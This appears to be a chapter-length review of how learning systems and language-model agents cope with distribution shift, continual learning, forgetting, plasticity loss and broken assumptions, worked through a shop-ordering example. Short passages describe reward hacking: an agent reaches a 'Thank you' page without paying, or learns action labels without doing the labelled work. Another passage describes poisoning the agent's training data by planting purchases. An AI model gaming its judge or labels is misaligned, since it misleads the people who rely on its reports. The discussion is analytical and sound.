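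An error bound in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, separates the sources of error. Let ĥ be the rule learned from n old examples, and let R be its error rate after the change. With high probability,

$$R(\hat h)\le \min_h R(h)+2C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}+2\,\mathbb{E}\,|f_{\text{old}}(X)-f_{\text{new}}(X)|+2\,d_{TV}(P_{\text{old}},P_{\text{new}})$$

The first term is the lowest error rate that any rule in the chosen family could achieve. In the second term, C is a constant and d measures how complex the family is. The third term measures how far the right answers have changed, and the last term measures how far the inputs have changed. More old data reduces only the second term. New inputs without answers can help the agent estimate the last term but not the third. For the swapped stickers, the last term is 0 and the third is 2, so the bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

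Even a visible change can be ambiguous. If 70% of crates had carried an A before March, a swap would cut that share to 30%, and a CUSUM test would detect the fall within about 27 crates. But the share would fall in the same way if the depot had kept the old meanings and started sending more long-life yoghurt. Reweighting, a popular method of adapting, gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the results in one and badly damages them in the other.

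### When a system can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* is easier in one respect, because the inputs are new. The learner trains only on familiar inputs and must then flag unfamiliar ones, such as a product the till has never recorded. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when any algorithm can be guaranteed to do this well. They consider a set of possible situations, each with a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of unfamiliar inputs and the share of each in use. Detection is *learnable* for that set if a single algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the lowest error its family of rules allows. It must do this in every situation, at a rate fixed in advance.

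They prove that detection is not learnable over all possible situations, because normal and faulty conditions can produce the same data. Suppose a working till reports exactly 40 sales of crisps on 3% of evenings and a faulty one reports 40 on 6%. If the till is faulty on one evening in ten, a report of 40 is more likely to be genuine, because 0.9 × 3% is more than 0.1 × 6%. If the till is faulty half the time, the report is more likely to be false. The agent has trained only on evenings when the till worked, and those records are the same in both cases, so it cannot learn from them whether to treat a report of 40 as genuine.

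Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable for families of rules that have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) but can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. This result is surprising because limited complexity normally makes ordinary classification learnable.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be learned under some conditions. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If the number of possible familiar distributions is finite, the requirement is what they call compatibility, which means that for each familiar distribution, one rule has to be nearly the best both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input that might come with it. A designer can meet this condition only by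 restricting which inputs might occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the limits to a measure of how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, so the problem is not just where to set the threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the learner may use any rule and the number of examples it needs may vary by situation. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie. But detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. The learner can then accept everything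 within τ of a training example and reject the rest. If τ is 5 and sales on ordinary evenings have been 20, 35 and 60 bags, it accepts 15 to 25, 30 to 40 and 55 to 65. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have convenient properties such as this separation. That is plausible for photographs of unrelated objects but less reassuring for a long deployment. Someone has to know τ before the new inputs arrive, and Zhu and colleagues note that unfamiliar classes are hardest to reject when they closely resemble known ones. Lehman and colleagues' unfamiliar mushroom violates the separation condition because of such a resemblance. Detectors can also wrongly reject a familiar object because it appears in a new setting.

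### How much of the past to use

Slow drift poses a different problem. An agent that knows demand is changing still has to decide how many past days to average when it estimates today's demand. Suppose daily sales of oat milk vary around their average with standard deviation σ, and the average rises by δ a day. An estimate based on the last n days has an expected squared error of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\left(\frac{\delta n}{2}\right)^2$$

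The first term comes from random variation, which a longer window averages out. The second comes from delay, because the data in the window are on average about n/2 days old. The error is smallest when n is the cube root of 2σ²/δ².

| | Drift δ = 0.01 a day | Drift δ = 0.0001 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Best window, with σ = 1 | 27 days | 585 days |
| Squared error with a 27-day window | 0.055 | 0.037 |
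| Squared error with a 585-day window | 8.6 | 0.0026 |

If σ is 10 cartons, the faster drift adds one carton to daily demand every ten days. With a 27-day window, the agent's estimate is typically wrong by a little over two cartons. With a 585-day window, it is about 29 cartons too low, and the squared error is about 155 times larger than with the 27-day window. Under the slower drift, the 27-day window is the worse choice, but its squared error is only about 14 times larger than that of the 585-day window. An agent with no idea how fast demand is changing should therefore prefer the shorter window.

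The agent could do better by estimating the drift from the data, but it needs a longer record for that. When it fits a straight line to 27 days of sales, the standard error of the slope is about 0.025, two and a half times the drift itself. To measure the drift to within half its size, it needs about 78 days, nearly three times the best window. For the slower drift it needs more than four and a half years. If the drift stays the same over that longer period, the agent can extend the line to the present and remove the delay. If demand speeds up or levels off, the agent again has to choose how many past days to use, this time to estimate the slope.

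### Regret when the best choice keeps changing

So far the agent has observed everything it had to estimate, but in a *multi-armed bandit* problem it sees only the results of its own choices. Suppose it buys from one of K suppliers each week and learns how much profit that supplier's goods make, but nothing about the others. Its *regret* is the profit it loses compared with always buying from whichever supplier is currently best.

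Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit how much the suppliers' average profits may change in total over T weeks. They call this limit the variation budget, V_T. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of the order

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains the powers. Suppose the agent forgets everything and starts again every n weeks, and the averages change by v a week. Learning about the suppliers afresh costs about √(K/n) a week, and relying on old information costs about vn a week. The two costs are equal when n is the cube root of K/v², and each is then about (Kv)^{1/3} a week. As v rises, this reset interval shrinks at the same rate as the best window for a drifting average.

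If V_T stays fixed while the agent runs for longer, the average regret per week approaches zero. Running eight times as long multiplies the total regret by only four, so the weekly average halves. But if the suppliers keep changing at the same rate, V_T grows in proportion to T, and so does the total regret. In the worst case, the weekly average then never falls below a fixed level, because the agent has to keep relearning things it once knew. That average is proportional to the cube root of the rate of change, so if suppliers change a thousand times more slowly, it falls only tenfold.

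Better algorithms cannot remove this lower bound on regret. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that periodic resets, sliding windows and giving less weight to older observations all achieve the best possible order of regret. But the bound assumes that the agent cannot predict the changes. If a supplier raises its prices every December, an agent that has learned the pattern can do much better.

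### What knowledge, experiments and questions add

All these limits depend on what the agent observes and what it assumes beforehand, so it can improve its position by changing either. Background knowledge can tell it when to expect a change. In one version of the detection problem, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe, the change has a known chance ρ of happening at each observation. If the agent accepts a probability α of raising the alarm too early, the average delay is roughly

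$$\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{|\ln(1-\rho)|+D}$$

For the half-standard-deviation shift, with α = 1% and ρ = 1%, the delay is 34 observations. If the agent has read that the supplier is about to reorganise and reasonably raises ρ to 10%, the delay falls to 20 observations.

The same formula works when D is zero. The stickers then provide no evidence of a swap, but if the chance of one is 1% a week, a swap is more likely than not after 69 weeks. This is a good reason to set a revalidation date that applies even when nothing looks wrong. The agent still needs an estimate of ρ, which it cannot get from the stickers.

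Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong background assumptions about how the old and new tasks are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some more favourable settings, most of those examples can be new inputs without answers, which are usually easy to collect.

An agent can run an experiment to get evidence that its ordinary work would not produce. For example, it could keep one A crate in the fridge for a week and have someone check the yoghurt. If the depot had swapped all the stickers, the check would show it. In a decision process, the divergence D depends on the agent's policy, because the agent's actions affect what it observes. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes with Model Changes* (2016) uses this divergence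 as its central quantity. A policy with a larger divergence detects the change sooner, so the policy that earns the most today may be slow to detect it. For instance, an agent that always buys from one supplier will not find out that another has become cheaper.

Experiments cost money, however, and some are too dangerous, such as testing whether a product still contains nuts by selling it to a customer with an allergy. The agent also needs a reason to doubt the stickers, since it cannot test every assumption every week.

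Asking someone is often easier. An email to the depot could answer a question that years of sticker records could not, provided someone there knows the answer and replies. People can also supply the missing outcomes by checking a random sample of crates. If the depot has swapped the stickers on only 5% of crates, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one swap. The agent can then combine the new answers with its old records. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to weight the two according to how many examples there are of each and how different the old and new data are. These methods help only if the agent acts on the answers, and language-model agents sometimes see evidence of a change without acting on it, as a later section describes.

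Sometimes only the owner's goal changes. When the owner starts saving for a refit and no longer minds a gap on the shelf, the customers and supplier behave as before, and the till works as before. No test on the shop's sales can detect the new goal, so the agent has to ask the owner or wait to be told.

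## Why updating a network during use is hard

After the agent learns about the refit from the owner, or about the smaller cases from a short delivery, it still has to change its behaviour. It can keep notes, as the next section describes, or training can continue during use and change its weights. The second approach is called *continual learning*, and it must also preserve the earlier abilities that are still needed. Few operators attempt it with large networks. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

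### How new data damages old answers

Suppose a model orders crisps with the formula

$$\text{cases}=u+v\,m$$

where m is 1 on the evening of a football match and 0 otherwise. There have never been matches nearby, so training has set u to 2, which is right for ordinary evenings, and left v at 0. Then a stadium opens, and match evenings need 6 cases. The weights u = 2 and v = 4 would get both kinds of evening right.

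The agent now takes one training step on a match evening. The squared error is (u + v − 6)² = 16, and its slope with respect to each weight is 2(u + v − 6) = −8. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so with a step size of 0.25 both weights rise by 2. The order for a match evening is now 4 + 2 = 6 cases, which is correct, but the order for an ordinary evening has doubled from 2 to 4. A match evening gives no information about how much of the shortfall comes from each weight, so the step divides it equally.

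This damage to earlier abilities is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In a large network, almost every ability shares weights with others, so a model that practises ordering may get worse at reading invoices. There are three main remedies.

*Replay* mixes stored old examples into the new training. If every step uses one ordinary evening and one match evening, the weights settle at u = 2 and v = 4. Replay requires storage and extra computation, and stored examples can go out of date. If ordinary demand has risen to 3 cases but the stored evenings still show 2, training on an equal mixture of old and new evenings leads to a prediction of 2.5.

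A *penalty* discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. In the shop it could be λ(u − 2)², with no penalty on v, because v had no effect on ordinary evenings. The agent can then discard its old records. But the penalty also hinders corrections, so if λ = 4 and the true ordinary demand is 3, u settles at 2.2. Meinert and colleagues add that protection accumulates over a system's lifetime unless the system can learn which constraints are obsolete.

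Methods that use *separate modules* freeze the old weights and give each new task its own. This preserves the old answers, including any that have become wrong. The network has to grow with every task or use up a fixed supply of spare weights. Many of these methods also need a label that identifies the current task, which nobody supplies during unsupervised operation.

For language models, replay and penalties work fairly well together. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested them with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Standard LoRA training caused severe forgetting. Combining an approximate form of replay with a light penalty for departing from the original model's answers reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average without slowing the new learning. A penalty ten times stronger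 almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned slightly less.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that models forget more when they imitate supplied answers than when they learn by reinforcement from their own attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting can be predicted from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, but it can take longer. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-weight model that learned to answer science questions by reinforcement kept more of its old internal structure but adapted more slowly.

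### The temporary drop during an update

Replay doesn't protect the shop at every moment. Before the first step, the error on ordinary evenings is zero, so the stored example has no slope and doesn't change the step. The ordinary order jumps from 2 cases to 4, just as it would without replay. The stored example then pulls it back, through 3, 3 and 2.75. It takes 14 steps in all to get within 0.1 of the right answer. Smaller steps lower the peak, but only to about 3.1 cases.

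Researchers call this drop and recovery the *stability gap*. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) identified it in several standard methods, including replay and penalties. Earlier researchers had missed it because they tested networks only after each task, whereas this study tested after every update. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found a severe drop even with ideal replay, so storing more or better examples will not remove it. *Chunking* (2023) found the drop when new batches of data came from the same distribution as the old ones, so it can happen even if the world has not changed.

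An operator can avoid most of the harm by training a copy while the old version stays in use. This requires enough computing power for both, and the copy must at some point be ready to take over.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, whether or not it retains the old ones. In the best-known demonstration, Dohare and colleagues drew pairs from 1,000 classes of photographs to create up to half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new photographs of the same pair, and moved on to the next. Since later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, any decline in test performance had to come from the network.

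Early on, the networks classified up to 88% of test photographs correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop in accuracy from 89% to 77%. In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned 100 classes, five at a time, while training continued on the earlier ones. By the end, its accuracy was 5% below that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

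The third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk by reinforcement learning. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, a standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. A network can also lose plasticity when its environment stays the same. With constant friction, the algorithm improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode.

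In the robot's network and the 18-layer one, many units had become dormant, or hardly ever active. In many networks, a unit that outputs zero for every input also receives no corrections, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which gives a tiny proportion of the least-used units new random weights at every step. Networks with this change kept learning throughout the experiments. Keeping all weights small also helped, although in the constant-friction experiment it left the weights too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking. Meinert and colleagues point out that continual backpropagation does nothing specific to prevent forgetting. It can reset a unit that is needed only at certain times of year, because that unit looks unused the rest of the time.

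Dohare and colleagues could not afford a systematic study of large language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran a more limited one in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, using eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, one language after another, and repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell.

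At first, practice in other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. In every model the benefit eventually started to shrink, and this happened later in larger models. For a model with P weights, the turning point came after roughly

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the number of weights therefore delays it by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees with separate work that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite, in which billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together from the start.

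These results do not show that today's largest models stop learning. Learning Vietnamese is easiest at the turning point, so a model just past it still learns well, and the paper describes the effect as relatively small. The formula extrapolates from models much smaller than those in commercial use. The cause is also unclear. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of units became dormant, but the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse with no further rise in dormant units.

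The volume of new text is unlikely to be the problem for the shop, because at 400,000 tokens an evening the agent would need 34 years to get through a single block. The greater risks are that the model lost some plasticity before release, or that reinforcement learning could cause a collapse like the walking robot's with far less data.

### Practising in a world that does not reset

An agent that learns during use also has to practise where it works. A robot that knocks a cup off a table has to wait for someone to pick it up, and an ordering agent that tries a new supplier spends real money.

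One solution is to train a second policy to undo the work of the first. *Leave no Trace* (2017) alternates between a forward policy, rewarded for doing the task, and a reset policy, rewarded for returning to the kind of state in which attempts begin. While the forward policy acts, the system checks how much reward the reset policy could expect from the current state. If that amount is too low, the system aborts the attempt and starts the reset before the situation gets worse. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, also pairs two policies, with one learning to move an object into a bin and the other learning to put it back.

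The method assumes that some policy can undo the task, and even then people may have to help. In *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), people manually reset a real robot every 400 steps, or once every 20 attempts. The researchers found that a few such resets were necessary because the robot could not recover from certain states.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured what happens as mistakes become harder to undo. In one task, a simulated arm moved objects to targets on a table. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets. Agents trained with resets never lost the object. When the researchers added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often but no run ended in a permanent loss, so the cause was irreversibility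 and not the difficulty of the task.

A small chance of an irreversible mistake at each step adds up to a large chance over a long run. Better planning can sometimes remove the danger. In one navigation task with a trap, a method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings sometimes got caught while exploring, but its final policy crossed the trap at speed and always escaped.

Phone agents pose a further difficulty because much of what they change is not on the phone. Resetting the phone cannot withdraw a social media post, for example. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on cloud-hosted Android phones, where a full reset takes several minutes. After each attempt, they returned the phone to its home screen but let other changes persist, such as new files. They accepted that some changes could not be undone, and argue that such leftovers teach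 an agent to cope with real conditions.

Beechey and colleagues also made the agent clean up after itself. A task can have a setup phase, in which the agent creates whatever the task needs, and a teardown phase, in which it removes what it made. The agent has to succeed at each phase before it can start the next. With eight tasks, the agent learned these extra phases without doing worse at the main ones. But in their first experiments, they still had the cloud provider wipe the phones periodically, because leftovers can make a task trivial, for instance if the file the agent is supposed to create already exists. The agent also can't reverse everything during teardown. For example, it can delete a post, but some people may already have read it.

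### Three systems that updated their own weights

Work from 2026 shows that updating a network during use can produce large gains, but in each case people had supplied something that an unattended agent would have to provide for itself.

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents ACuRL, a method for agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots. The agent first explores a program. A language model then writes 256 practice tasks, the agent trains on them by reinforcement learning, and the language model writes harder or easier tasks depending on the results. Across six programs, three rounds of training raised success rates by 3 to 29 percentage points. The method also helped after software updates, a move from Ubuntu to Windows, and changes in screen resolution, which had cut success by up to 51%.

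Xue and colleagues say these gains came without catastrophic forgetting, which is true of the average over the six programs but less so of individual ones. One model's success rate with presentation software rose from 31.1% to 40.7% after training on it. Further training on an algebra program and then a spreadsheet lowered the rate to 33.9%, removing about 70% of the gain. The average over the six programs still rose, from 23.9% to 25.9%.

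*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes robots that start and stop their own training. Each robot has a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's sensor readings and reward over the next 15 steps. The robot starts training when either prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, and stops when the errors, the reward and several internal measures have settled.

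The researchers slowed one leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third of its normal speed. The robot walked steadily again after about four minutes on average, although one run never settled and the system ended the attempt. They also moved a policy from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car. The car drove jerkily and crashed, then stabilised after about eight minutes and regained its simulated level of reward after roughly half an hour. When the researchers put socks on its rear wheels, the reward fell by about 20%, and the car learned to drive a little more slowly. The average error in predicting the car's sensor readings hardly rose, because a clear error in predicting its turning speed was averaged with many ordinary readings.

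Domberg and Schildbach train only on data from after the change, so that outdated experience does not keep the car cornering too fast. This leaves old skills unprotected, and the car might have to relearn them if the socks came off.

In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an office agent that learns at two speeds. After failures, a language model writes short instructions that take effect immediately. The system also collects later attempts and uses them to fine-tune the weights when the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard for 30 minutes. It discards attempts made before the latest instructions, because training on them would penalise mistakes that the instructions had already corrected.

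In a simulation of 30 workdays, the instructions raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 21.4% to 28.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 40.6%. The share of file-editing tasks completed without any error stayed at 2.0% with instructions alone and reached 16.5% with fine-tuning. Scores on multiple-choice questions fell slightly as training shifted the model towards editing files. Feedback was plentiful in the simulation, since every question came with the result of the previous one.

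| System | Who supplied the reward | Who supplied the resets | What started the learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACuRL | A language-model judge, which agreed with people on 93.7% of 288 attempts | The training software, which built fresh copies of the programs in 5 to 10 minutes | The researchers |
| World-model trigger | A formula written by the designers, such as speed minus a penalty for collisions | The simulator in simulated runs; the researchers do not describe how the real car got back on track | An unusual prediction error |
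| MetaClaw | A model that scores the agent's attempts | None within a simulated day; the benchmark supplied each day's work | Enough new attempts, and an absent user |

Only the robots started learning in response to a change in the world. MetaClaw's schedule for fine-tuning depends on the user's habits, so the system would fine-tune even in a month when nothing needed to change.

### Wrong feedback and planted data

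The shop has no formula for a good order and no judge to assess one. The owner may correct a bad order but may also be too busy to do so, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence that the order was right. Evidence also arrives slowly. One round of ACuRL uses 256 tasks, with several attempts at each. The shop agent gets one attempt at each order and needs more than eight months to place 256 of them.

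An automatic judge would provide more feedback, but some of it would be wrong. Beechey and colleagues' judge was about 90% accurate. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. The judge then approves 9% of all attempts correctly and another 9% by mistake, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the mistakes are random, better behaviour still receives more reward on average, and learning is only slower. Consistent mistakes are more harmful. If the judge accepts any run that ends on a page headed "Thank you", the agent can learn to reach that page without completing the payment.

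Other people can also exploit an agent that learns from their behavior. A sales representative could buy 100 bags of crisps on a few match evenings to teach the agent to order more. As the two-weight model shows, false records of match evenings can also raise orders for ordinary evenings, so checking the records of ordinary evenings would not reveal the source. The owner can limit any one customer's influence or have a person check the training data, but both measures delay the agent's response to a real rise in demand.

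### Why every update needs new tests

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so it is no guide to the error rate after an update. Testing every new version on the same evenings also weakens the guarantee on the measurements. For one model and 1,000 representative evenings, the chance of a measurement being off by more than five percentage points was at most 1.3%. For 52 weekly versions, the chance that at least one measurement is off by that much is at most 70%. Lowering that bound to 1.3% takes about 1,790 evenings, and it holds only if nobody uses the test results to design the next version.

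Rarer failures take more test runs to detect. To be 95% confident that a model makes a particular dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without that mistake. If the model is updated every night, the developer needs another 3,000 runs after each update. The tests also have to cover behaviour the update wasn't meant to affect, because training on new data can make a model forget what it learned earlier. For example, a model that trains on stock levels might become less careful about checking labels for nuts.

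MetaClaw's published procedure puts the new weights into service as soon as training ends, without testing them first. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but if a shop's agent were updated this way overnight, the owner would open the next morning with a changed agent that nobody had checked.

### Whether staged updates are enough

A practical reply is that these problems don't require a new kind of learning algorithm. Developers can train a copy, run *regression tests* to check that it still does everything the old version did, release it to a few users, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. The stability gap then occurs before the copy is in use, and the tests catch most forgetting. If every update starts from the originally released weights, any loss of plasticity does not accumulate across updates.

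This reply is convincing for most businesses, and it is close to what the FDA's change control plans require, but the process takes time. Suppose a chain of shops needs a week to collect corrected orders, a day to train the network, a day to test it and two weeks for a trial in ten shops. The other shops have to use the old version for those 23 days. If the supplier has halved the size of a case of crisps, someone has to correct every order for crisps in the meantime.

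A shorter trial is less informative. Suppose a bad update raises the share of wrong orders from 4% to 20%. A cumulative-sum test with one false alarm per 10,000 orders needs about 52 orders to detect the change, and ten shops place that many in just over five evenings. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% takes about 2,000 orders, or nearly seven months. A two-week trial therefore protects against large failures but not small ones, and a business with only one shop can't test an update in another shop first.

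Rollback restores the earlier weights but does not cancel the orders that the bad version placed. It also brings back a version built for the world before the change that prompted the update. The owner needs an option besides keeping the bad version or restoring the old one, such as having the agent draft orders for a person to approve.

How much delay a system can tolerate depends on what it can do while it waits. Domberg and Schildbach compare two damaged robots. A factory inspection robot only has to relearn enough to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has to keep adapting, even if the attempt causes further damage, because nobody is coming to repair it.

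## How language-model agents cope when their assumptions fail

An agent can change its behaviour through in-context learning, without waiting for new weights. Suppose the shop agent orders two cases of crisps on Monday, and Tuesday's delivery note lists 24 bags instead of 48. The harness adds the note to the agent's *context*, the text that a language model reads before it chooses each action. The model can infer from the note that a case now holds 12 bags, so it orders four cases.

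When the harness starts a new run on Wednesday, the delivery note is no longer in the context, so the agent will order two cases again unless something outside the model has stored the lesson. Adapting across tasks is therefore harder than adapting within one. Within a task, the agent has to notice the evidence, work out what has changed and revise its plan. To benefit later, it also has to record what it learned, find that record when it is relevant, and correct it when it goes out of date.

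Harnesses keep lessons in several places. A *memory* file holds facts, and the harness puts it in the context at the start of every task. A *skill* is a file of instructions for one kind of job, which the agent opens when it needs them. Some harnesses also let the agent search records of earlier runs. Even a single long task can require notes, because a context has a maximum length. In the training environments that *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) describes, the agent writes a file about the state of its work when the context is nearly full, and the harness then clears the context. The new context contains only the location of that file, so the agent loses any fact it did not write down.

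### Breaking one assumption of a working solution

Singh and colleagues define novelty as a change that breaks an assumption behind a successful run. They built a program called AGNI to produce such changes automatically. It starts from ordinary terminal tasks and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every stage.

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
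2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they relied on, such as an installed program or a writable folder.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent observes, which actions it can take, which actions the rules permit, or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a solution for it. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the grader and the original one fails.
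5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task without a warning. AGNI requires at least one success, and it checks that the successful runs met the change and adapted to it, without cheating the grader.

Singh and colleagues then tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. Each model attempted every task five times, with the same harness. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the change.

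| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
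| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average drops are 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Drops in points can make weak models look more robust than they are, because those models start with low scores. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points, which was two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost 9.1 points, a tenth of its successes.

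An agent's performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it would adapt when they changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the changes but almost 13 points lower after them.

These results do not show how often real changes make agents fail. AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, and most changes in a real environment may be of this kind. If one in twenty changes broke the shop agent's method, and the agent failed to recover from 30% of those, only 1.5% of changes would cause a failure. But AGNI also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, so the hardest ones are missing.

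The task selection probably inflates GPT-5.5's results, since GPT-5.5 has solved every task in the set at least once. Other models might have had an advantage if their methods happened to avoid the changed part, but this was rare. Depending on the collection, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs encountered the change, and at most 2.7% succeeded by avoiding it.

### Seeing a change without working out what it is

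Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals tests to find out what made the changed tasks hard. This time, the instruction told the models exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. On average, the models regained 71.7% of the points they had lost (range 59.2% to 82.1%), so most of the difficulty lay in finding out about the change. The remaining 28% or so of the loss came from tasks that the models failed even when told what had changed.

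The agents had often noticed the evidence that something was wrong. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read the runs turn by turn and recorded whether each agent recognised that something was unusual, diagnosed the cause and revised its strategy. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was unusual in 80.6% of runs, diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 80.0%, 55.3% and 47.1%. In about a third of all its runs, Grok-4.20 recognised a problem but never changed its approach. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed. A shop agent with this habit would read "minimum order: four cases", submit the same order for two cases again, and stop after the third error.

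The stronger models also used 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on a changed task than on the original, while the weaker ones added less than one. Allowing a model to reason more between actions often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high, so more reasoning does not reliably help.

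These findings seem to conflict with Holder and colleagues' report that the ability to characterise a change did not significantly help agents in DARPA's programme. The choice of changes probably explains the difference. Some of DARPA's agents, like the shop agent that counts bags, never relied on what had changed. AGNI's filters remove nearly all cases in which an agent could succeed this way, so an agent usually has to understand the problem to overcome it. Designers may therefore gain more by choosing a method that depends on fewer assumptions, where possible, than by trying to improve the agent's ability to diagnose changes.

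### Training agents to expect changes

Developers can also train a model to adapt better before they release it. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights, on sets of 8,000 terminal tasks. When they used ordinary tasks and GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, the model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed tasks.

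They then replaced half of the training tasks with versions that AGNI had changed. Success on changed tasks reached 27.6% when the changed and unchanged halves came from different tasks, and 29.5% when the training set contained each task in both forms. In the second case, success on original tasks also rose slightly.

Making the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying further improved success on changed tasks. Asking for these labels in the instructions raised success from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with the request raised it to 37.9%. A model can learn to produce a label without doing what the label describes. Rewarding particular patterns of labels achieved little more, and one such reward lowered success to 25.1%.

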